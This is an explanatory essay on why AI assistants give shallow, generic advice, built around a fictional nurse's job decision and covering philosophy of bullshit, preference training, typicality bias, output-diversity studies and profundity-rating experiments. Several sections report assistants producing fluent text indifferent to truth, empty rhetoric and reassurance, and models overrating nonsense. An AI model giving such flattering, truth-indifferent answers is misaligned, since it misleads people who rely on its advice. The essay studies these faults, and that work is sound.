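# Why language models give shallow, generic advice, and how to tell fluent text from substance

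## What counts as shallow advice

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer chat assistants that run on these models. People use the assistants to write code and letters, and some also ask about their own lives, such as whether to leave a job, how to mend a friendship or what makes a life go well. A common complaint is that the replies are shallow. They read smoothly and sound wise but tell people nothing they did not already know. "Shallow" covers several different faults, and a reply can have one of them without the others.

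Take a nurse who works three twelve-hour nights a week on a hospital ward and earns $4 an hour extra for night hours. A clinic has offered her a day job, five days a week, at $9,000 a year less than she makes now. She is worn out. She is also in line to become charge nurse, the nurse who runs the ward during a shift, next spring. The clinic wants her decision by Friday, and she asks an assistant whether to accept. The nurse is fictional, and so are the three answers that follow. The first is pseudo-profound:

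Advice is shallow when it doesn't help the reader decide what to do. Consider this passage: "The path you seek is already walking within you. When the healer becomes the threshold, every door opens into stillness. Choose not the work but the becoming of the work." The sentences are fluent and sound like guidance, but they don't identify a problem, describe an action the reader could take, or give a reason to prefer one option over another.

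The second consists of platitudes:

> This is a big decision, so take your time. Money matters, but it isn't everything, and your health has to come first. Make a list of pros and cons, talk to people you trust and listen to your gut. Whatever you choose, you will grow from it.

The third has substance:

> You are weighing leaving nights and leaving the hospital as if they were one change. Your night bonus comes to about $7,500 a year ($4 × 36 hours × 52 weeks), and you would lose it in any day job. If you leave the hospital, you also lose the other $1,500 and your turn as charge nurse, and you work two more days a week. Before Friday, I would ask your manager for a day post on your own ward. If she can offer one by the summer, I would turn the clinic down. If she can't, I would take the clinic job, because another year of nights will hurt you more than the promotion will help.

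All three answers are fluent. Fluency is how easily a text reads, whatever its content, and it is easy to produce. *Deep-sounding but utterly hollow* (Thomson, 2026) describes InspiroBot, a website that fits deep-sounding words into a grammatical sentence at the press of a button and sets it on an artistic background. Nobody means anything by these sentences, yet readers try hard to find a message and blame themselves when they fail. Thomson takes an explanation from Gordon Pennycook, a researcher known for asking people to rate how profound such sentences are. In Pennycook's account, readers assume that the author of a well-formed sentence gave as much thought to the meaning as to the wording.

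Substance, which is harder to find, consists of claims or reasons that are clear, open to dispute, relevant to the question and new to the reader. For example, the nurse's manager could dispute nearly every line of the third answer.

### Four faults

A pseudo-profound statement is a grammatical sentence that sounds deep but has no clear meaning. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, called this fault "unclarifiable unclarity": the text is obscure, and any attempt to clarify it produces something that is no longer a version of the original. He also described a test, which he credited to Arthur J. Brown, of adding or removing a negation to see whether the sentence becomes more or less plausible. "When the healer becomes the threshold, a door opens into stillness" is exactly as believable with "no door" in place of "a door", so a reader who agreed with the original had not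 grasped any claim in it. A sentence whose plausibility doesn't change is unclear, but some unclear sentences may pass the test.

Advice can also use clear words without making a clear point. Suppose a sage had told the nurse that a river never asks the way. Anyone can understand the sentence, but nobody could tell from it which job to take. Cohen made one exception, to allow for good poetry. He accepted that an unclear text may still be worth having if it is suggestive and makes the reader think. The first answer might do that for some nurses, but they would have to supply the reasons themselves.

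The second answer instead offers platitudes, which are clear and usually true statements so familiar that the reader learns nothing from them. "Money isn't everything" easily passes the negation test, since "money is everything" would startle most people, but the nurse already knew it. This fault depends on the reader as well as the sentence, so the third answer would have it too if she had asked her manager about day posts last week. The closing promise, that she will grow from whatever she chooses, fits Cohen's separate category of comments that are clear and logical but hopelessly speculative, because she will never find out how much she would have grown in the other job.

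Another test is whether the advice fits the person who asked. Generic advice would suit almost anyone with a similar question. The second answer would serve a plumber or a violinist equally well, and it includes the words "take your time" although the nurse has a Friday deadline. Fit is separate from novelty, since advice can have either one without the other. A careful explanation of how to negotiate stock options might be clear, true and entirely new to the nurse, but no use to her. A reply that she works nights, feels worn out and must answer by Friday would fit her and hardly anyone else, but it would only repeat what she had just typed.

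The feeling that advice fits is a poor guide to whether it has substance. The education blog Learning Spy describes the Barnum effect, which the psychologist Paul Meehl named after the circus showman. People tend to recognise themselves in vague, general statements, which may be why horoscopes stay popular. A tired nurse may likewise feel that "Your health has to come first" was written for her.

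An answer with substance can still be false, and the third answer runs the greatest risk of this. Suppose her shift runs from seven to seven and the hospital pays the bonus only from eleven at night. She then earns it for eight hours of each shift, the yearly figure falls to about $5,000, and leaving the hospital costs $4,000, not the $1,500 the answer gave. The answer would be wrong but still clear, new to her and specific to her case. She could also catch the mistake by looking at a payslip, which wouldn't help her check whether doors open into stillness.

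Platitudes can still be useful as reminders. A nurse who has spent a week comparing salaries may have lost sight of how ill night shifts are making her, and a friend who tells her that her health comes first may help her more than another calculation would. Such reminders add no information, but they draw attention back to what a person already knows. It is hard to tell from a single typed question whether someone needs one.

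Knowledgeable people also fall back on platitudes when strangers ask them for advice. In *Against Advice*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how the novelist Margaret Atwood told an interviewer that new writers should write every day, then admitted that she doesn't do so herself. Callard writes that she does much the same when students ask her how to become philosophers, giving them advice that won't mislead them but won't get them anywhere.

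Callard explains this by distinguishing instructions from coaching. Instructions serve a goal the person already has, such as putting toner in a printer, and a stranger can give them. Coaching changes what a person values and how well she pursues it, and the coach has to know her particular weaknesses and how far she has come. People who ask for advice, in Callard's sense of the word, want instructions that have the effect of coaching, and Callard thinks no such instructions exist.

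The argument is persuasive for a question like "how do I become a writer?", where a generic reply may be the best that a stranger, human or machine, can give. It is weaker for the nurse's question. Much of what she needs is closer to instructions, and a generic reply ignores the figures she supplied.

### Indifference to truth

The four faults concern the text and its reader, but the best-known philosophical account of empty talk, Harry Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988, first published in 1986), concerns the speaker. Frankfurt found the essence of bullshit in "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter chooses statements for their effect and does not care whether they are true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks grandly about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants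 the audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings and is not trying to change anyone's beliefs about American history.

Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and still be fake because of how it was made. By this standard, every sentence in the platitude answer could be correct, and the answer would still be bullshit if its writer chose the sentences to seem caring without considering whether they were true for this nurse. Frankfurt also says that people reliably bullshit when they have to talk about things they know too little about, and someone who must answer every question about every career is usually in that position.

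Cohen thought this account missed a class of cases. A sincere mystic who believed every word of the pseudo-profound answer would not be a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, but her sincerity would not help the nurse. Cohen therefore located the fault in the text itself. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to define "clear", and that an original and complex text may look obscure until scholars work out what it means. This reply has some force in defence of Hegel, but much less in defence of three sentences to a nurse, who can reasonably expect to understand them by Friday.

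### The deepity

Some sentences seem both true and important because they are ambiguous. One reading is true but trivial, the other is false but would be earth-shaking if it were true, and the listener takes the truth from the first and the importance from the second. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, called such a sentence a "deepity", a word he took from the daughter of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

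Dennett's example is "Love is just a word". This is true of the word "love", as it is of the word "cheeseburger", but false of love itself, which may be an emotion or a relationship but is not a word. Dennett expects the objection that the speaker surely meant something else, and replies that the speaker no doubt did, but didn't say it.

Advice has deepities too, and "everything happens for a reason" is probably the most familiar. Its trivial meaning is that every event has causes. The clinic may have made its offer because another nurse resigned, but that doesn't tell her what to do. The phrase can also mean that events serve a purpose, so the offer reached her because she was meant to have it. That would settle her question if it were true, but nothing in her situation supports it, and an offer from a second clinic on the same day would be "meant" in the same way. Asking the speaker which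 meaning they intend usually stops the phrase from seeming profound.

Quillette's *Deepities and the Politics of Pseudo-Profundity* (2018) distinguishes deepities from lies, clichés and truisms, which is useful for judging advice. A platitude has one meaning, which the reader already knows, while a deepity has two, which the reader has to separate before seeing that neither helps.

### How an assistant is made

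Frankfurt wrote about people with motives. Whether his account applies to a language model depends partly on how the model comes to produce its words. Developers build an assistant in stages, which *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for researchers outside computing.

The developer first trains the model to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it, using trillions of tokens taken largely from web pages. After "The study found that", for instance, the model might give "participants" a probability of 8 percent and "women" 6 percent. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the nurse's message, a base model might write a reply or another paragraph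 of her story, since either could come next on a web forum.

The developer then trains the model to imitate example answers. The method is still next-token prediction, but each text now pairs a request with a good response. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, learned from about 13,000 such examples written by people. Newer systems often use millions, some of them machine-written.

Imitation teaches the model the form of an answer but not which of two answers is better, so developers add preference training. People, or other models in their place, rank several answers to the same request. In the usual version, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings and give any answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting how far it drifts from what it learned earlier. A newer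 method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rankings.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) finds Frankfurt's indifference in this last stage. It argues that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, that none of these carries information about truth, and that training therefore builds in indifference without anyone intending it. This goes too far, since raters can mark an answer down for being wrong, and Barolo lists accuracy among the things they compare. It would be more accurate to say that truth affects the score only as far as the rater notices it. A rater who never works out the nurse's bonus, for example, can't reward an answer for getting it right.

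*Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further and treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. The paper also draws on a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. The soft kind is much easier to attribute to a model, but it drops Frankfurt's requirement that the bullshitter hide what he is up to. The nurse can check an answer for all four faults without knowing whether the model has motives.

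A user or a company can also change how a finished assistant writes, without retraining it, by using a persona prompt. This tells the assistant to answer as a character such as a guru, a sage or an expert, for example by putting "You are an ancient master who has seen a thousand lives" before the nurse's question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why this works. A base model has to learn how many kinds of people write and talk in order to predict stories, speeches and forum threads well. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* lists heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers among them. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant, but the others remain available, and any text in the input makes some continuations more likely and others less. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this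 explains.

On that account, the line about the ancient master makes the model more likely to produce the sort of thing ancient masters say in books and on websites. It doesn't change the model's parameters or add any facts about night bonuses or hospital promotions.

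## Why training favours general statements

An assistant may give generic advice because it has too little information about the person asking, because the raters whose judgements were used to train it liked familiar wording, or because it learned from text that is full of stock advice. All three explanations may apply to a single reply. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it concerns stories, jokes and survey answers rather than advice.

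### Missing context

The nurse typed out her hours, pay and deadline, but other people type only "Should I leave my job?" Suppose that four kinds of people send this message equally often: a nurse worn out by night shifts, a graduate bored in a first job, a father whose employer wants him to move to another city, and a clerk of 63 who will soon be able to draw a pension. Suppose also that general advice scores 5 out of 10 with each of them, while advice written for one of them scores 9 with that person and 2 with the other three. The specific advice then averages (9 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3.75, so an assistant that has to answer at once does better on average with the general reply.

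More information can reverse this. If the probability that the nurse is asking is p, advice written for her scores 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p on average. This exceeds the general advice's score of 5 only when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 percent. A passing mention of "shifts" might raise p from 25 to 40 percent, but general advice would still score higher, at 5 points to 4.8.

The assistant could also ask a question before giving advice. If the reply reveals exactly who is writing, the next answer scores 9 instead of 5, a gain of 4 points minus any harm from the delay. "Do you work nights?" helps less. A quarter of the time it identifies the nurse, who then gets an answer that scores 9. Otherwise it leaves three equally likely people, for whom general advice is still the best choice and scores 5. The average is (9 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 6, a gain of 1 point before accounting for the delay.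 A question that all four people would answer the same way does not improve the score.

Ordinary preference training does little to reward clarifying questions, because a rater who compares single replies sees the question but not the better answer it would have led to. Rewarding the whole conversation may not solve the problem. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask simulated users five questions before a second model responded to their problem. The users preferred different kinds of explanation, such as stories or formal definitions. The questioning model received a reward only at the end, based on how well the final answer suited the user.

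On one medical problem, eight users had entirely different preferences, but the questioner asked them all the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of these mattered to any of the users. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, and the questioner did not change its next question in response. On competition mathematics problems, it asked every user the same list of questions.

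Bose and colleagues blame the reward, which doesn't show which question helped, so training settles on a list of questions that works tolerably for the average user. The results of their own method support this explanation. It first learns from complete user profiles which preferences tend to go together, then picks each question for what the answer would reveal. When two users gave different answers, this method changed its next question 39 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 28 percent for the trained questioner. It also achieved 77 to 87 percent of the improvement that full knowledge of the user would have brought, compared with the trained questioner's 55 to 76 percent.

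Answers written for the average user, without asking any questions, scored 72 to 82 percent and beat the trained questioner on three of the four sets of problems. As in the example of the four askers, a reply aimed at everyone is hard to improve on by asking poor questions. But the experiment covered only simulated users and their preferences about explanations, so it can't show how well a model would learn to ask about a pension or a sick parent.

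Missing context can't explain the platitude answer to the nurse, however, since she had supplied her figures and her deadline.

### Typicality bias

A rater choosing between two equally good answers may pick the one that sounds more familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it is a major reason why assistants return to the same few answers. The idea rests on older findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

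To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that raters had scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had the same correctness score. They measured familiarity by how probable each answer was, per token, under a base model. They then tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

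More familiar answers were more likely to be preferred, with either of two base models. The fitted weight on familiarity, α, was 0.57 with one and 0.65 with the other, where 0 would mean no bias. Raising an answer's familiarity from one standard deviation below average to one above raised its chance of being preferred by 17 to 19 percentage points. *Verbalized Sampling* also tested five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50.

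These results show that raters reward typical text, but not that they are wrong to do so. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer, better organised or closer to the question, and that answer may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect real quality that the correctness score missed. One of the four collections in the second test also contains judgements by GPT-4 rather than people.

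A small bias of this kind can have a large effect once training acts on it. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and let q(y) be the answer's true quality. The reward is then

r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

The developer then looks for the new probabilities, π(y), that maximise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y))

where β sets the size of the penalty for leaving the base model. At the maximum, this expression has the same value for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability from a low-value answer to a high-value one would raise the average. Solving for π(y) gives

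π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Putting in the reward from the first line turns the α term into an extra power of p(y):

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. With no bias, α is 0 and the probabilities don't change. Any positive α shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

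Suppose a base model has three equally good replies to the nurse, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α/β = 1. The power is then 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and divide each by their sum, 0.38, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most common reply was 2.5 times as likely as the least common before training and is 6.25 times as likely afterwards. If α/β were 4, the most common reply's probability would rise to about 0.92.

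The bias also matters when the rare reply is better. For the rarest reply to become as likely as the most common one, its quality must be higher by (α + β) × log(0.5/0.2). If α equals β, that is twice the advantage it would need if raters did not prefer familiar text.

The measured α of about 0.6 isn't enough to work out how strong this effect is in any real assistant. The strength also depends on β, which developers choose, and α was measured with the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The formula favours whichever answers the base model already gave the highest probability, and these are platitudes only if the training text made platitudes the most probable answers.

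### Asking for several answers at once

If the base model's variety survives training in some form, a different request might bring it out. *Verbalized Sampling* is named for one such request, which asks for several answers, each with its probability. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee produce the same joke five times, while one request for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different ones. The most likely list of jokes has some variety in it, even though the most likely single joke is always the same.

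Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised a measure of variety in meaning by 1.6 to 2.1 times. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for a plain list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so the probabilities added little beyond the list. They helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

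*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request covered 93 percent of the possible answers and the verbalized version covered 87 percent. With a small Llama model from Meta, the verbalized version covered one percentage point more than the plain request.

Other experiments also suggest that a model can describe a range of answers it doesn't produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When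 they forbade 42, it returned 37 about half the time.

Bans fail in a similar way in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated almost 45,000 stories with 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When they forbade the most overused names, the models repeated new ones instead. Repetition fell by 89 percent on average when the model wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. A user who forbids "listen to your gut" may likewise get "trust the process" instead.

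These methods solve only part of the problem for someone who wants advice. Five replies to the nurse would probably include a less obvious suggestion, such as asking for a day post on her own ward. She would still have to recognise it as the best, and none of the replies would contain a fact that she or the model lacked.

### Stock phrases in the training text

Base models learn from web pages that include a great deal of self-help and inspirational writing, so a model asked about leaving a job may repeat phrases that appear on thousands of those pages. This is the simplest explanation for platitudes, but the part of it most relevant to advice is still largely untested.

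*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a program that searches the training data of the open model OLMo for word-for-word matches with its output. In one example, the program matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in OLMo's Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A researcher could search for "whatever you choose, you will grow from it" in the same way. A match would show that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the page containing it, or the number of such pages, caused the model to produce it.

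The most thorough attempt to trace the source of stock output is a study of stories, and it provides evidence against simple copying. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for a story 5,000 times each, with requests as plain as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 results, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had someone called Elias.

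They then looked for these words in the training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the four models' generated stories, compared with about 3 in contemporary novels, 4 in web fiction and 53 in the stories used to train OLMo 3 after its base training. Of those 78,958 stories, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. Many of the rest were fan fiction or had adult content.

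The share was higher in the later stages, at 3 percent of the stories for imitation, 8 percent of those for preference training, and 11 percent of those for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers it generates itself. A small set of examples may therefore shape the output far more than its size suggests. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers the model towards the safest stories it has seen, but they leave this for others to test.

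*The Last Fingerprint (2026)*, a study of why models use so many em dashes, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models from different companies. Models trained on similar web text differ widely in how often they use the dash, and some never use it. The paper argues that base training creates the tendency and later training determines how strongly it shows. Advice may work the same way. However, "take your time" is common on the web and "Elias" is a rare name, so frequency in the training text could explain more about why models give generic advice than about why they write about lighthouses.

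### Where in training the variety goes

In some models, most of the narrowing happens outside preference training, the stage where raters' choices enter. This suggests that typicality bias is not the main cause of sameness in those models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three versions of Olmo 3 built from the same base model. It measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning, across 15 kinds of task. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

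| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think model imitated worked solutions from only two other models and lost most of its variety at that stage, which left little for preference training to remove. The Instruct model learned from a broader mix of examples and lost more variety than Think did in preference training. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began its imitation stage from the already narrowed Think model. Its broader examples restored a median of 40 percent of the variety Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training examples matters, as well as the method.

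They found that Think lost 78 percent of its variety on requests about contested values, more than its average loss. The wording often stayed varied, or became more varied, while the meaning narrowed, so a user who presses "regenerate" may get the same advice in new words. Some narrowing is an improvement, though. On one set of programming tasks, more than half of the lost variety came from dropping wrong answers, and a model used as a judge rated the trained models' stories above the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

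Other model families show different patterns. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that variety in Tulu 3 fell from 22.5 percent in the base model to 5.3 percent after imitation and preference training. Jang and colleagues tested how closely models could follow a stated set of probabilities, and found that OLMo 2 got worse at every stage after base training. A Mistral model also did worse than its base, although its makers describe imitation training but no preference training. A Qwen model did not get worse after further training on ordinary text, mostly computer code. So narrowing can happen without raters, although the people who write or select examples for imitation may share the raters' taste for familiar answers.

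Models' answers can be more varied than people's as well as more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four small models with people by checking how often two answers to the same question matched. On three large opinion surveys, three models' answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did, while the fourth model came close to the human level. On programming problems, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than human programmers' were, and the two Qwen models' programs were less alike.

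Further training on human answers corrected both errors. After about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make a model worse at first. The model that had started closest to people on one survey became more than twice as repetitive before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that as a model's probabilities approach those of its target, its variety must approach the target's too, so imitation does not inherently make a model's answers more alike.

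Variety is only a partial measure of what training does to advice. Preference training has also been associated with more empty rhetoric, more reassurance and models rating profound-sounding sentences more highly, all of which a count of distinct answers would miss. It also matters whose advice a model is meant to match, since a model that matched the full range of advice on web forums would tell people to listen to their gut as often as the forums do.

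## How people and models rate profound-sounding text

Preference training rewards whatever raters prefer, so it matters whether raters can tell a deep sentence from one that only sounds deep. Psychologists have tested this by asking people how profound they find meaningless sentences. Other researchers later gave the same sentences to language models, which developers also use as raters.

### Sentences built from buzzwords

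Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took ten sentences from two websites that generate them automatically. One site uses words from the Twitter posts of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on holistic health. The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, uses a list of profound-sounding words that its creator compiled. Both arrange the words into grammatical sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

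Pennycook and colleagues compare "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" with a jumble of the same words, "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". Both are empty, but correct grammar makes the first look as though somebody meant something by it.

In the first of four studies, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated the ten sentences on a scale of 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) and 5 (very profound). The students were asked to think about what each sentence might mean and were not warned that a program had combined the words at random. The average rating was 2.6. Eighteen percent of the students gave an average below 2, and 27 percent gave an average above 3.

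The other three studies recruited American adults online and added real posts by Chopra, motivational quotations and plain facts for comparison. The table gives the average ratings.

| Study | People | Generated sentences | Chopra's posts | Motivational quotations | Plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (with Chopra's posts) | 2.72 (with generated sentences) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
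| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

The researchers chose Chopra's posts for their vagueness, so the posts do not represent his writing as a whole. People who rated the generated sentences highly also tended to rate the posts highly, with a correlation of 0.88 in the second study.

On average, people's ratings put the three kinds of statement in the expected order, but the quotations scored only a third of a point higher than the pseudo-profound sentences in the third study and 0.84 points higher in the fourth. Participants were much surer about plain facts such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", and 80 percent of the ratings for those facts were a 1.

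The quotations came from an internet search for motivational sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". Their meaning is clear, but some readers would call many of them platitudes. A rater could do very well on this test by giving every platitude a 4 and every random sentence a 1. The test therefore measures whether someone notices that a sentence is meaningless, but not whether they notice that a clear sentence tells them nothing new.

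### Who falls for it

Participants also solved problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, how much does the pen cost? Most people think of $1 first, but the answer is 50 cents. In the first study, students who solved more of these problems gave the meaningless sentences lower ratings. The correlation was −0.33, which when squared means the problems accounted for about 11 percent of the differences in their ratings. A second set of reasoning problems, used in all four studies, gave correlations from −0.21 to −0.34.

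Later research has had similar results. *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that linked higher profundity ratings to lower cognitive ability and greater faith in intuition.

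Reflective people may be better at noticing that a sentence is empty, or they may be stricter about everything. To separate these explanations, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating of the meaningless sentences from their average rating of the quotations. Someone who is equally strict about both gets a score near zero, while someone who sees through the nonsense gets a high score. This score correlated with reasoning at 0.23 in the third study but only 0.10 in the fourth, which could be chance. The fourth study's correlation rose to 0.19 when the researchers left out people who had heard of Chopra. There is therefore only modest evidence that reflective people detect nonsense rather than just give lower ratings.

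In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the plain facts, and they also rated the nonsense more highly than the others did. Pennycook and colleagues compare this general willingness to accept statements with the Barnum effect. In the classic demonstration, from 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, made of 13 vague statements from an astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of them.

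### The same sentences rated by models

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, repeated the test with GPT-4 and five smaller models. They used the 20 generated sentences and ten Chopra posts from Pennycook's second study, plus ten quotations and ten plain facts. Each model rated every statement 20 times on the original scale.

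The models gave the pseudo-profound statements an average of 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people. It isn't clear whether 3.70 is the average for GPT-4 alone or for several models, because the researchers present it as a result for models in general but say their main text gives statistics only for GPT-4. One model, Tk-Instruct, instead rated even the motivational quotations lower than people did.

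People accepted the nonsense as profound, though less readily than models did. Their average rating was 2.56, and a 2 on the scale already means "somewhat profound". Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat the midpoint of 3 as the border between profound and not profound. By that standard people rejected the nonsense and models accepted it, which is a sharper contrast than the scale's labels support.

GPT-4 ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order as people did, but rated all three higher, by amounts that did not differ significantly. It may therefore have had a general tendency to give high ratings, rather than a particular tendency to overrate nonsense. That explanation fits the smaller models less well, because Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the pseudo-profound statements, and both versions of Llama-2 overrated those the most.

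A high rating can also be correct, because a random procedure can produce a meaningful sentence. The researchers made an extra set of test sentences by swapping words in the original ones, and their example is "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past." This passes Cohen's negation test, since it would be much less plausible to say that forgiveness means holding on to that hope. Most readers could also explain the sentence in other words. The researchers left the extra set out of their main analysis because its ratings did not differ from the others.

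### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts

Herrera-Berg and colleagues tried ten versions of the instructions, two of which included worked examples. One gave the sentence "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity" and explained that it was not profound, because its words meant nothing together. The other gave three such sentences. Both lowered GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense to about the human level without changing its ratings of quotations and plain facts. They helped the other models much less.

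GPT-4 could therefore separate most of the nonsense from the quotations once it had an example to go by. But this was a large hint that the people in the original studies didn't get, and nobody told them that some of the sentences were meaningless. Nonsense in plainer words would also have been a harder test, because the examples used the same kind of vocabulary as the test sentences, and GPT-4 could have succeeded by giving low ratings to anything with words like "karmic" in it.

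In another version, the researchers told the models to think step by step, which often improves their answers to reasoning problems. It made no significant difference here, but the models could produce only a single token, the rating itself, so they couldn't write out any steps. In six more versions, the researchers told the models to compare each statement with ordinary or motivational sentences before answering, and these also failed under the same limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 would have rated the statements if it could have written out its reasoning first.

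Of the two Llama-2 models, the one with preference training rated every kind of statement higher than the one without it. Both rated the nonsense higher than people did, so preference training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the one with preference training had probably also been through imitation training, which could account for part of the difference. Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* found that preference training increased empty rhetoric in text written by Llama-3-8B.

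### What later models do

These results come from 2023 models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the profundity test with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is a test of how models judge literary quality. According to AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026), the German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models often praised "pseudo-literary" nonsense as good writing, even with their reasoning features switched on.

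Some models give more encouraging results on BullshitBench, which measures how often a model objects to a question that makes no sense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to object more than 70 percent of the time, well ahead of GPT and Gemini models. A model that objects to a nonsensical question might still give a nonsensical aphorism a 4, since an aphorism isn't a request. But the improvement suggests that language models don't inevitably accept nonsense.

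### The guru effect

Readers usually know who is supposed to have written a sentence, and this can change how deep it seems. Sperber, in *The Guru Effect*, argues that people too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp" when the author is an intellectual authority. His explanation is that a reader who trusts an author expects the text to be worth understanding. If the reader can't find a meaning, they could conclude that there isn't one, but trust makes them more likely to conclude that the meaning is too deep to state plainly, and then the obscurity counts in the author's favour.

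Sperber also argues that the effect can reinforce itself as it spreads through a population. Suppose a philosopher's admirers praise a book none of them has understood. A new reader sees the praise, blames herself for her confusion and adds her own praise. The next reader has more reason to trust the philosopher, although nobody has learned anything from the book.

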